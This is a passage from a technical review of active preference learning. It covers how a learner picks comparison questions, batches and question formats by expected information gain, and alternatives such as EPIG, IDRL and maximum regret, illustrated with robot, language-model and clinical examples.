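This can't happen with two options unless people give the same answers whichever one they prefer. It also can't happen if people report their true favourite some fixed share of the time and otherwise answer from a distribution that doesn't depend on that favourite. But Pallone and colleagues warn that an option whose answers are only approximately a mixture is probably not worth including either.

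### Ranking items against a reference

The largest test with human answers comes from a related problem, learning which things people find similar. *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (Canal, Fenu and Rozell, 2019) places items on a map so that similar items are close together. Each question asks a person to rank several items by their similarity to a reference item. A tuple is the reference plus the items to rank, so a tuple of size 3 is an ordinary comparison of two items, and one of size 5 has four items to rank.

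Their method, InfoTuple, scores each tuple with the answer form of EIG, with the map in place of w. Four assumptions make this quick to compute:

1. Given the true map, each answer is independent of earlier answers.
2. A ranking depends only on the distances from the reference to the items being ranked.
3. Earlier answers matter only through the current best estimate of the map.
4. Each true distance follows a bell curve around its estimated value, with the same variance for every distance.

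The learner can then draw a few hundred sets of distances from these bell curves and use them to calculate both entropies. The fourth assumption is the weakest. Canal and colleagues set the shared variance equal to the spread of all the distances on the current map, which need not shrink as answers come in. InfoTuple's score therefore assigns the same uncertainty to a distance the learner has measured many times as to one it has barely measured.

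On a simulated map of 500 points, InfoTuple did better than random tuples and an earlier method called Crowd Kernel Learning, which measures only the information about the reference item's position. This held even when a third of the simulated rankings contained errors, and when the errors followed a different model from the one InfoTuple assumed. Larger tuples chosen by InfoTuple also did better than smaller ones after each ranking was counted as a series of comparisons between neighbouring items. Random tuples of different sizes performed about equally by that measure, so the extra benefit of a larger tuple came from choosing its items well.

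The team then collected 192,000 answers about 3,000 food images from more than 7,000 online workers. They tested tuples of sizes 3 and 5, chosen by InfoTuple or at random, and measured how well each map predicted 1,200 further comparisons. InfoTuple's larger tuples gave the best accuracy for the total time people spent answering.

People's answers were also more consistent with the learned map for tuples of size 5 than for size 3 (p = 0.007). Canal and colleagues suggest that extra items provide context. Two foods might resemble the reference in different ways, and a third could clarify which kind of similarity matters. This is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate this effect. The researchers compared each group of answers with a map learned from the same group, and with more than 80,000 answers per group, even a small difference would be statistically significant.

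In a separate test, workers ranked random tuples of size up to 10. Answering times rose modestly up to size 7, which has six items to rank, and much faster after that.

### Bits per second

If larger questions mainly save interactions, their value depends on how long people take to answer them. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured this for a task in which the learner must work out which words have positive connotations. In one format, people picked the most positive word from a list and said whether it was positive or negative. In another, they ranked all the words and marked where the positive ones ended. With K words on the list, the average times were close to these formulas:

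time to pick one word = 4.01 + 0.63 × K seconds

time to rank all the words = −0.32 + 4.41 × K seconds

Labelling a single word took 4.37 seconds. The next table combines these times with the number of questions a learner needed to classify 75% of words correctly. The learner chose the words by information gain, and simulated people answered the questions.

| Format | Questions needed | Seconds per question | Total time |
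|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed less than half as many questions as picking one word, but took slightly longer overall. Both were much faster than labelling single words.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recommend choosing the format and number of words that yield the most bits per second. They estimate that the rate for picking one word peaks at three words, while the rate for ranking keeps rising up to ten, the longest list they considered. They also estimate that ranking has the higher rate at every list length, but the total times for four words don't match this estimate. The difference is small, and a learner's accuracy need not rise in proportion to the information it gains.

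The best format also depends on the people and the interface. Offering more options helped more when people could reliably order similar words, as in the three-option example at high β. With different assumed answering times, the best question became a choice between two words. The time formulas depend only on the length of the list, but people probably need longer when the words are closely matched. A learner may well choose such lists once it has learned the easy cases.

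Other recent work uses larger questions without choosing them by EIG. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), an AI model that can interpret images ranks three to five randomly chosen images at a time. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, choose sets of options by their average uncertainty. They point out that earlier performance guarantees for ranking feedback did not improve with longer rankings and could get worse. A guarantee describes only what a method is certain to achieve, so a weaker one doesn't show that longer rankings provide less information in practice.

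### Comparing different kinds of question

A robot can also ask for help in ways other than comparisons. INQUIRE, a system described by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, chooses between four formats by treating every answer as a choice between motions:

- **Demonstration.** The person picks one motion from all possible motions.
- **Preference.** The person picks one of two motions.
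- **Correction.** The person changes the robot's motion, which shows that they prefer the new version to the old one.
- **Approval or disapproval.** Approving a motion counts as choosing it over all the others, and disapproving counts as the reverse.

The softmax then gives a probability for every answer in every format. INQUIRE calculates the information gain of each possible question from the same sampled values of w, finds the best question in each format and compares them. It represents "all possible motions" with a random sample. A demonstration is therefore a best-of-K question with a very large K, which helps to explain why INQUIRE began with one in three of the four simulated tasks. In those tasks, it then asked mostly for preferences. In the fourth, which did not allow demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to preferences.

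INQUIRE can also account for the person's effort by dividing each format's information gain by the logarithm of an effort value. Fitzgerald and colleagues give an example with values of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for an approval question. With these values, INQUIRE selected more approval questions.

The logarithm makes this scale hard to interpret. A demonstration costs four times as much as an approval question, but needs only 1.86 times as much information to score equally well. The result also depends on the unit of cost. If the costs were in minutes and the designer converted them to seconds, 20 and 5 would become 1,200 and 300, and the demonstration would need only 1.24 times as much information. A cost of 1 would mean dividing by zero. Dividing by the cost itself, as Martín-Urcelay and colleagues do, avoids these problems.

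Averaged across the tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards than learners that used a single format or always asked for demonstrations before preferences. But its simulated teacher made no random errors, and INQUIRE used β = 20 for every format. Fitzgerald and colleagues expect real people's errors to depend on the format, and suggest giving each format its own β. For example, an imperfect demonstration may still be nearly right, but a mistaken "disapprove" is the opposite of what the person meant.

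## How should a batch of comparisons be chosen together?

A learner that asks one question at a time can use each answer to choose the next question, but many projects can't work this way. Developers of language models pay many annotators to work in parallel, and their answers arrive after a delay. Retraining a large neural network after every answer would also be slow. With a robot, the owner has to wait while it updates its posterior and searches for the next pair of motions. Learners therefore often choose a batch of comparisons, collect all the answers and only then update. A batch gets a separate answer for each pair, unlike a single question with several options.

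Filling a batch of ten with the ten pairs that have the highest EIG tends to work badly. If the best pair has motions that differ mainly in their distance to the laptop, the runners-up will often be near-copies of it, and the learner will ask almost the same question ten times.

### Joint information

The remedy is to score the batch as a whole. For a batch of b comparisons with answers y₁ to y_b, the joint EIG is

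joint EIG = H(y₁, …, y_b) − sum over the b comparisons of the average over w of H(y_i | w)

The first term is the entropy of all the answers together. The second is the sum of the expected noise in each answer, because the choice model treats a person's errors on different questions as independent once w is known. The answers themselves are not independent, since they all depend on the same unknown w. If one answer helps predict another, their joint entropy is less than the sum of their separate entropies, so adding up the separate scores counts the shared information twice.

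Suppose the learner asks about the same strongly contested pair twice, where the gap is equally likely to be +4 or −4 and β = 1. Each question has an EIG of 0.87 bits, so the separate scores add up to 1.74 bits, but the learner starts with only 1 bit of uncertainty about w. The two answers agree 96.5% of the time, so "A, A" and "B, B" each have a probability of 0.482, while "A, B" and "B, A" each have a probability of 0.018. The entropy of these four outcomes is 1.22 bits. Subtracting 0.26 bits of noise leaves a joint EIG of 0.96 bits, so the second question adds only 0.09 bits.

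| Batch of two | Sum of separate scores (bits) | Joint EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps ±4, asked twice | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Gaps ±4, plus an unrelated pair with gaps ±1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gaps ±0.5, asked twice | 0.087 | 0.085 |

In the middle row, the second pair concerns a different, equally uncertain weight. It scores only 0.16 bits by itself, less than a fifth of the repeated question's score, but it makes a better batch than repeating the question does. The last row shows that repetition is not always wasteful. When people answer a pair almost at random, one answer gives very little information, so a second is worth nearly as much as the first.

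These figures assume that the person's errors are independent each time. Someone who sees the same pair twice in ten minutes may remember their first answer. If they always repeat it, the second question adds nothing and the joint EIG is 0.87 bits. Sending the pair to two annotators makes independent errors more plausible, but the annotators may have different values.

### Building a batch one comparison at a time

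Checking every possible batch is out of the question. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten comparisons from just 200. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, build the batch greedily instead:

1. Draw M values of w from the posterior and compute the answer probabilities for every candidate under each one.
2. Start the batch with the candidate that has the highest EIG.
3. For each remaining candidate, list every combination of answers to the batch so far plus that candidate. Under each w, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate answer probabilities. Average these products over the M values of w.
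4. Compute the entropy of the combinations, subtract the answer noises, and add the candidate with the highest joint EIG.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the batch is full.

The learner must use the same M values of w for every question, because it can detect the overlap between two questions only by comparing their answers under the same w. In the example above, the greedy method would start with the ±4 pair. It would then add the unrelated pair rather than the copy, because the unrelated pair raises the total by 0.16 bits and the copy raises it by 0.09.

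The resulting batch has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the joint EIG of the best batch of the same size. Submodularity guarantees this bound because the learner fixes the whole batch before receiving any answers.

Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on image labels rather than preferences. To create redundancy, they used a set of handwritten digits with three slightly different copies of every image. With batches of ten, taking the highest-scoring images did worse than picking at random, while BatchBALD was unaffected. On the ordinary digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 when taking the highest-scoring images, and it performed almost as well as choosing one image at a time. Digit labels contain little noise, however, so repeating a question is more wasteful there than it would be with people's preferences.

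Large batches are hard to score. Ten two-way comparisons have 1,024 combinations of answers, but fifty have about 10¹⁵, so the learner has to sample the combinations. It also needs many sampled values of w, because with M values the estimated joint EIG can't exceed log₂ M, which is 6.6 bits for M = 100. Once the batch can tell the samples apart, adding another candidate doesn't raise the estimate. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) identifies the number of posterior samples as the more serious obstacle. Its method draws a simulated answer to each question already in the batch, retrains the model on these answers and then scores the next candidate, which avoids computing large joint probabilities. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, keep the joint score but approximate it with less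 computation.

### Spreading out the high-scoring pairs

Biyik and colleagues, in their 2024 work on batches for robots, avoid the joint score. They compute the ordinary EIG of 500,000 random pairs, keep the best 200 and choose ten of these that are far apart. They describe each pair by its list of feature differences, and measure how similar two pairs are by the straight-line distance between their lists. They propose four ways to spread the batch out:

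- **Medoids.** Sort the 200 pairs into ten clusters and take the most central pair from each.
- **Boundary medoids.** Do the same, but only with pairs on the outer edge of the cloud of 200.
- **Successive elimination.** Find the two pairs that are closest together, discard the one with the lower EIG, and repeat until ten remain.
- **Determinantal point process (DPP).** Use a probability distribution over batches that favours variety, and look for the most probable batch.

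A DPP makes the probability of a batch proportional to the determinant of a matrix, with one row and one column for each pair in the batch. Let q₁ and q₂ be the EIGs of two pairs, and let s be their similarity, which is exp(−distance²/(2σ²)). It equals 1 for identical pairs and approaches 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. With the settings that Biyik and colleagues used, the matrix has q₁² and q₂² on its diagonal and q₁ × q₂ × s in the other two places, so

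determinant = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Two near-copies that each score 0.87 bits, with a similarity of 0.99, have a determinant of 0.011. Replacing one of them with a pair that scores only 0.5 bits but has a similarity of 0.1 to the remaining one raises the determinant to 0.187. In larger batches, the determinant likewise favors informative pairs that differ from each other. Finding the most probable batch exactly is too slow, so the learner again adds one pair at a time, choosing whichever gives the largest determinant.

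Swapping the two options in a pair reverses the sign of every feature difference, so "A or B?" and "B or A?" can be very far apart in straight-line distance even though they are the same question. As described, all four methods could put both into a batch. Treating a pair and its swapped version as identical would fix this. The pre-selection is also a risk, because spreading out the batch cannot help if the best 200 of the 500,000 pairs all concern the same weight.

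D-optimal design, which Shen and colleagues use to choose batches for language models, does not have the mirror-image problem. For two pairs, the gain is

½ ln[ (1 + a₁v₁)(1 + a₂v₂) − a₁a₂c² ] nats

where v₁ and v₂ are the posterior variances of the two gaps, c is their covariance, and each a is β² p̂(1 − p̂) for that pair. This too is a determinant that falls as the pairs become more alike, but its measure of likeness comes from the posterior. Swapping the options in one pair changes the sign of c and leaves c² the same.

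To search quickly, Shen and colleagues estimate how much each pair contributes to the score the whole pool would have, then keep the pairs that contribute most. This shortcut weakens the protection against repetition. Questions of a type common in the pool get low estimates, but two copies of a rare pair get equal estimates, so the batch may well include both.

### How well the robot batches worked

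Biyik and colleagues compared their methods on five simulated tasks: reaching, driving, tossing, landing a spacecraft and swimming. Each method learned 100 random reward functions using 60 questions, or 90 for the spacecraft, in batches of ten. The simulated people never made mistakes, although the methods allowed for them. The researchers measured how quickly the estimated weights aligned with the true ones.

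The DPP did best on every task except the spacecraft landing, where successive elimination did best. Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs was the worst method overall. The DPP also beat a random search for the batch with the highest joint EIG on the same four tasks (p < 0.005), but this search could run for only as long as the slowest of the other methods. The team didn't test the greedy construction from BatchBALD. It would have been a fairer test of the joint score, because with 200 candidates and 1,000 sampled values of w it would need a few hundred million multiplications per batch, which a computer can do in seconds.

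Choosing questions in batches took much less computing time. Choosing them one at a time took from 36 seconds per question for driving to 146 for swimming, while the batch methods took about 3 to 4 seconds per question, or roughly half a minute for each batch of ten. In the first four minutes of computing, the one-at-a-time learner could therefore choose about six driving questions or one swimming question, and the DPP learned much more in that time.

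However, this comparison changes two things at once, because the one-at-a-time learner searched over all possible motions while the batch methods used a fixed list. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the times. It also affected the quality of the questions. The search over all motions worked poorly for tossing and for the spacecraft, and the one-at-a-time learner fell behind there even when the team counted questions instead of seconds. They expect it would beat the DPP if it used the same list, but considered this too slow to run. By their timings, choosing each question this way should have taken at most about half a minute, since a batch already requires scoring the whole list once.

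The clearest evidence that batching slows learning per question comes from an earlier version of the work in Bıyık's thesis, which scored pairs by volume removal. In one artificial task, the robot could set the features directly, so searching for a good pair was easy. Over ten runs, the robot learned significantly faster per question when it chose questions one at a time than when it used successive elimination to choose batches of ten. Both methods beat choosing questions at random.

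The thesis also proves a very weak guarantee for the DPP, successive elimination and the plain top ten, all of which keep the single best pair in every batch. The proof assumes the other nine pairs contribute nothing, so these methods may need 30 times as many questions as the best adaptive plan to remove 95% as much volume. The guarantee applies to the top-ten rule despite that rule's poor results.

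Ten people also answered 150 questions each for driving and for tossing, in batches chosen by successive elimination with volume removal. The robot drove sensibly after about 70 answers and tossed reasonably well after about 100. The study had no comparison group, so it shows only that batches can work with real people.

### What a batch gives up

Scoring a batch jointly avoids repetitive questions, but the learner still can't use the first answer to choose the second question. The best one-at-a-time plan is never worse than the best batch, because a learner asking one question at a time could ask the same questions as the batch and ignore the answers until the end. How much better it is depends on the problem.

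The plate-carrying robot would learn much less from ten questions fixed in advance than from ten chosen one at a time. Suppose the owner's ideal speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, and the owner never makes a mistake. Each comparison then reveals whether the ideal is above or below the midpoint of the two speeds. If the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, it can halve the range ten times, gaining 10 bits and narrowing the range to about 0.01 metres per second. Ten questions fixed in advance can only divide the range into eleven pieces, each 0.9 metres per second wide, which gives 3.5 bits.

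Batches do better when there is more to learn. With a linear reward, each error-free answer cuts the space of weights along a plane through the origin, and a standard formula gives the number of regions that ten such cuts can create. The logarithm of that number limits the information in the batch:

| Number of weights | Most regions from ten fixed comparisons | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
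| 2 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 92 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 260 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 764 | 9.6 |
| 10 or more | 1,024 | 10.0 |

Choosing ten questions as a batch could thus give a robot with four weights at least a fifth less information than the 10 bits available from asking them one at a time. A reward model with thousands of features need not lose any information on its first ten questions, because each can concern a different combination of weights.

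Adapting also matters less when people's answers are noisy, because each answer then barely changes the posterior, and so barely changes which question is best next. In some models, adapting doesn't help at all. *BayesAME* (2026), which chooses test questions for evaluating AI models, uses a model in which the information from a batch depends only on how much the batch reduces a variance. The learner can compute this reduction before seeing any results, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. Comparisons don't fit this pattern exactly, because the information in a choice depends on how close the options are in reward, which the learner discovers from the answers.

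A learner can also vary the batch size. Biyik and colleagues found that larger batches in the driving task took less time per question but required more questions. They suggest starting with small batches, since the early questions are the most informative, and increasing the batch size over time.

### Recent batches for language models

Batches for language models are usually much larger than ten. Shen and colleagues tried sizes from 125 to 1,000, using existing reward models in place of annotators. With D-optimal design, the model learned more from the same number of labels when batches were smaller, but the other methods showed no clear trend. Retraining with 10,000 labels took a few minutes because they trained a small network on top of fixed features. They therefore recommend small batches and frequent retraining.

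*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a hint of how much adapting to the labels helps over a longer run. It used batches of 50 comparisons from a dataset of human judgements about chatbot answers. A D-optimal design that ignored the labels did well early on but improved little after that. Uncertainty sampling, which used the labels to choose each new batch, started more slowly but eventually caught up with the study's own method, which was the most accurate overall. The two rules also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results is due to adapting.

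Some recent systems don't use a joint score. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) takes 64 prompts at a time and generates sixteen responses to each. For each prompt, it selects the pair of responses for which the probabilities predicted by 100 reward models have the highest variance. Taking one pair per prompt prevents the batch from filling up with responses to a single prompt, but two similar prompts could still produce redundant comparisons. Other methods directly reward variety among the prompts. Taking the top-scoring examples is still used as a baseline. *CoAct* (2026) compares its method with three such rules, which score examples by the entropy of the language model's responses, the reward gap the model predicts, or both.

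Faster updating could make batches less necessary. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) choose questions for a neural reward model one at a time by EIG. They represent the model's uncertainty as a Gaussian over 200 combinations of its parameters, and update it using only the newest answer instead of retraining on all of them. Over 60 simulated answers, training was about five times as fast as with an ensemble of five networks, and predictions were at least as good. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of a large language model. Faster updating also wouldn't shorten the wait for annotators' answers.

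## Should the information be about every reward parameter?

EIG treats every bit of information about w as equally valuable. But a learner usually estimates w in order to make decisions, and some information about w doesn't affect them. For example, a parameter may matter only for options that will never arise, or many values of w may lead to the same best option. A learner that uses EIG can therefore ask questions whose answers don't change any decision.

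### A question that settles the wrong thing

Suppose a robot will carry coffee around a dining room that never has a laptop in it, but it learns its owner's preferences from simulated motions, some of which pass a laptop. The owner may want cups kept far from the laptop or within reach of it, and carried high or low. The robot's prior gives all four combinations equal probability, and β = 1.

The robot can ask one of two questions. In the first, the motions differ only in distance to the laptop, and the reward gap is equally likely to be +4 or −4. In the second, they differ only in height, and the gap is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The laptop question has an EIG of 0.87 bits and the height question 0.16 bits, so the robot asks about the laptop. Afterward, it still has a 50% chance of carrying the cup at its owner's preferred height in the dining room. The answer to the height question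 would have raised that chance to 73%.

The robot wastes only one question here because asking about the laptop again would add just 0.09 bits of information. With dozens of irrelevant weights, it could waste dozens of questions.

Learning the weights precisely can also be of little use even when every feature matters. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The angles between these weights and the true ones varied smoothly, but the costs of the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, because many different weights produced nearly the same driving.

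They then tested which kind of error predicts how well a car will drive in new situations. Path error, which measures how much worse the car's path is than the best one, had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new situations. Weight error, which depends on the angle between the estimated and true weights, had a correlation of only 0.28. Many simulations use this angle to measure how well EIG performs, including those in which Bıyık and colleagues compared it with volume removal, so their results are weaker evidence of how the robot will eventually behave than they seem.

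### Information about future answers

One remedy keeps the mathematics of EIG but replaces w with a target T, which is whatever the learner needs to know:

EIG about T = H(y) − average over T of H(y | T)

Anything in w that T leaves open adds to the noise in the second term, just as an unknown β does.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, use the answer to a future question as the target. The designer supplies a distribution of questions that the learner will later have to answer for itself. Each candidate's score, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), is the mutual information between its answer y and the answer y* to a target question, averaged over the target questions:

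EPIG = average over target questions of [ H(y*) − average over y of H(y* | y) ]

In the dining room, the target questions would all be about height. If the gap in a target question is +4 or −4, the height question gives 0.15 bits about the target question's answer and the laptop question gives none, so the robot would ask about height.

To compute the score, the learner averages p(y | w) × p(y* | w) over its sampled values of w, which gives the joint probability of each pair of answers. It repeats this for every target question, so scoring with 100 target questions takes about 100 times as much computation.

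One of the three criteria that MacKay derived in 1992 measured the average information about predictions at a fixed set of points. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) revived this criterion and named it EPIG.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that EIG can be high when the data carry almost no information about the quantity of interest. In their example, a learner measures an unknown smooth function at points far from the region of interest. Each measurement gives about half a bit of information about the function. As the learner takes more measurements at more distant points, the total information grows without limit, but the information about the region of interest shrinks to zero.

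Their experiments used classification rather than preferences. When the learner could choose from 100,000 unlabelled points, EIG did far worse than random selection because it kept choosing extreme points, while EPIG did well. EPIG also had a large advantage when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. On three standard datasets, EPIG either beat EIG or matched it. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that parameters and predictions are closely linked in linear models, so the advantage may be smaller for a robot with a few feature weights, unless some of those features are absent from its later work.

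### A test with treatment choices

Researchers have since adapted the score to other problems. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) uses it to estimate treatment effects from measured outcomes. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to pretrained models for tabular data. It also points out that the information about a target is zero exactly when no possible answer would change the prediction.

The clearest test on preferences is in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026). Two common drugs for Parkinson's disease affect symptoms differently, and there is no standard scale for weighing tremor against, for example, memory problems. A clinician therefore compares pairs of patient outcomes, each described by 13 scores. The researchers want to learn the treatment effect, which they define as the probability that one drug's outcome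 would be preferable to the other's for patients with the same characteristics.

They compared three targets using the same Gaussian process model: the whole reward function, the answers to individual comparisons between the two drugs' outcomes, and the treatment effect, which is an average over those comparisons. A learner can be very unsure how the clinician will answer a question and still expect to learn nothing about this average from the answer.

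This table gives the mean squared error of the estimated treatment effect, multiplied by 1,000, after 80 comparisons. The size of the effect is how much the drugs' outcomes differ.

| Treatment effect | Random questions | Whole reward (EIG) | Individual answers (EPIG) | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

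The choice of target mattered more when the two drugs differed more. With a strong effect, targeting the effect reduced the error to a fourteenth of EIG's. Every method started with 20 random comparisons. After 40 comparisons in total, EIG was no better than random questions for mild and strong effects. After 150, EPIG had almost caught up with the most specific target, but EIG had not.

These results are strong for a specific target, but the "clinician" was a program with a known linear reward. Real clinicians disagree with each other and contradict themselves, and Giordani and colleagues leave testing with them to future work.

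### Information about which policy is better

A robot needs a good policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It has only four moves, and walls are in the way. The two routes that could be best both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one also collects the apple and the other the corn. The robot can ask the person to rate foods, and a method that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four. But only the apple and the corn affect the choice of route, so two questions are enough.

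Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find the best policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Choose the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain. A policy's return is the total reward it is expected to collect.
3. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.
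4. Update the posterior and repeat, finding new candidate policies from time to time.

Lindner and colleagues seek information about the difference in return between policies because this avoids two problems with seeking information about which policy is best. With that goal, the learner would have to track a probability for every possible policy, which is impractical, and it might use questions to separate two policies that are almost equally good.

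IDRL did especially well in two tasks where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement. The table shows how far the final policy's return fell short of the best possible after 20 ratings:

| Choice of questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
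| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions for their information about the whole reward worked no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions along the entire corridor. IDRL first selected clips near the starting point, then clips from farther along as the robot learned to move.

The evidence from comparisons is weaker. In a driving task, IDRL was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. In eight movement tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few tasks. Finding candidate policies also made these runs take about 80 hours instead of 20.

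### Agreement between two guesses

Ellis and colleagues let the designer define the similarity of two reward functions with a function f(w, w′), which is higher when w and w′ are more alike in the ways that matter. The learner chooses the question whose answer is expected to make the remaining plausible reward functions most similar under f. Ideally, it would maximise the similarity between the learned reward and the true one. Because the true reward is unknown, the learner draws two values from its posterior and treats one as the truth.

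The score follows in three steps:

1. After an answer y, the probability of w becomes p(w) × p(y | w) / p̄(y), where p̄(y) is the learner's prediction of that answer. The same holds for w′.
2. The expected similarity after y is therefore the average of p(y | w) × p(y | w′) × f(w, w′) over the current posterior, divided by p̄(y)².
3. The learner expects to receive y with probability p̄(y). Multiplying by this cancels one factor in the denominator, and adding up the answers gives

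score = sum over answers y of [ average over w and w′ of p(y | w) × p(y | w′) × f(w, w′) ] / p̄(y)

Like the answer form of EIG, this needs only samples from the current posterior.

For the coffee robot, the choice of f determines which question wins:

| Two guesses count as similar (f = 1) if they agree about | Before any question | Laptop question | Height question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
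| Height and the laptop | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The laptop question doesn't raise the expected similarity at all if only height matters, but it is the better question if everything matters, as it is under EIG.

Ordinary EIG is a special case in which f is log p(w | y), the log of the posterior probability of w after answer y. This f doesn't depend on w′, so averaging p(y | w′) over w′ gives p̄(y), which cancels the denominator. This leaves the average of log p(w | y), which is minus the expected entropy of the posterior, so maximising it is the same as maximising EIG. The connection is somewhat formal, though, because this f doesn't compare two rewards.

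Ellis and colleagues tested three more natural measures. One asks how well each reward predicts the choices that the other would imply. Another converts each reward into softmax probabilities over a fixed set of options and compares the probabilities. The third, EPIC distance, compares rewards after removing differences that can't affect which policy is best. They ran three experiments, all with simulated people:

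- **Fifteen features.** The learner asked about options whose features followed bell curves, but its reward had to work for options in which ten of the features were always close to −1 or +1. The choice-prediction and softmax measures both beat EIG, and each did best when judged by its own standard.
- **A feeding robot.** The learner had to find out where a patient wanted the spoon. It asked about the motions of one robot arm, but the reward was for a different arm. All three measures beat EIG.
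- **Reddit comments.** The learner asked about comments from a forum for veterinary questions and had to judge comments from a philosophy forum. The rewards were random weightings of features such as sentiment and readability. The choice-prediction and softmax measures again beat EIG.

The new rule had an advantage in the comparison because it could use examples from the target domain and EIG could not. The team didn't compare their rule with EPIG, which can use the same examples. The first experiment also doesn't test whether the rule can ignore irrelevant weights. The ten altered features have almost the same mean and variance as before, so all 15 weights still matter about equally.

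### Maximum regret

Wilde and colleagues abandon information altogether. Their rule looks for two plausible values of w that would lead the robot to behave very differently, then shows the person the best path under each. Let a be the best path under w₁ and b the best path under w₂. Written with rewards, as Ellis and colleagues restate it, the rule picks the pair with the highest value of

p(w₁) × p(w₂) × [ R₁(a) − R₁(b) + R₂(b) − R₂(a) ]

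where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards under w₁ and w₂. The first difference is the regret if w₁ is true but the robot follows b, and the second is the regret if w₂ is true but it follows a. If both values of w lead to the same path, the score is zero, however far apart they are.

In a driving task with four features, EIG learned more accurate weights than maximum regret over ten questions, but both rules ended with equally good paths. Maximum regret did better in harder tasks, including one with a mobile robot in a building where a user could mark 18 areas as desirable or undesirable. In that task, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while EIG's paths were still about 15% worse than the best on average after eight.

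The questions were also easier for the simulated people, who picked the better path with an average probability of 0.94 in the driving task, compared with 0.84 for EIG. The rule favours pairs with large reward gaps under both values of w, although it doesn't model how hard a question is. Wilde and colleagues did not test it on real people.

The main drawback is that the robot has to find the best path for every value of w it considers. Wilde and colleagues computed paths for 200 values of w in advance, giving them 40,000 pairs to choose from. In the building, they had to recompute the paths for each start and destination. When finding a good policy takes hours of training, as it did in some of Lindner and colleagues' tasks, 200 policies would take hundreds of hours. The rule also compares only two values of w at a time, so it doesn't account for how many others the answer would make less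 likely.

### The case for learning everything

Plain EIG needs no target questions, candidate policies or similarity measure. This is an advantage when the designer doesn't know what the robot will have to do. If the coffee robot's owner later moves it to a study, the answer about the laptop becomes useful.

A narrow target can leave a robot unprepared when its task or environment changes. In the building task, the quality of the robot's path on one trip did not predict the quality of its path on another, because each trip depended on different areas. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL might not be the best way to learn a reward for use in other environments.

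Merker and colleagues found a related problem when they narrowed what people paid attention to. Their robot asked people to focus on the poorly taught features it was unsure about. In a study with 12 people, this improved the learned reward after ten questions. But in simulation, people considered only those features, so their answers contained no information about how to balance them against the others. A robot with an uncorrected prior then learned a worse reward than it would have without the instruction.

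They also tried choosing questions only for their information about the poorly taught weights, but this worked less well than ordinary EIG with a corrected prior. A better target doesn't help much if the learner's prior is misleading.

Pallone and colleagues offer a theoretical defence of EIG. They consider a random test question with n options and ask how often the learner will wrongly predict which option the person truly prefers. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that the error rate is at least the remaining entropy of the test answer, minus 1, divided by log₂ n. The learner can't have more information about the test answer than it has about w, so

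error rate ≥ ( initial entropy of the test answer − information gained about w − 1 ) / log₂ n

For example, if the test question has eight equally likely answers, its initial entropy is 3 bits. A learner that has gained only 1 bit about w must answer it wrong at least a third of the time.

But not every bit of information about w lowers the error rate. The laptop question gives 0.87 bits and does not change the robot's predictions about height. For a test question with two options, the bound is never above zero, so it is uninformative.

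Their simulations with physics papers are better evidence for EIG. They compared EIG with a rule that directly minimises the expected error on the next test question. The two rules were similarly good at reducing uncertainty about w and predicting preferences. The direct rule has to check every candidate question against every test question, so with the same amount of computing, EIG could choose from 149 papers instead of 15. But the test questions involved the same collection of papers as the learning questions, so EIG had little irrelevant information to gather.

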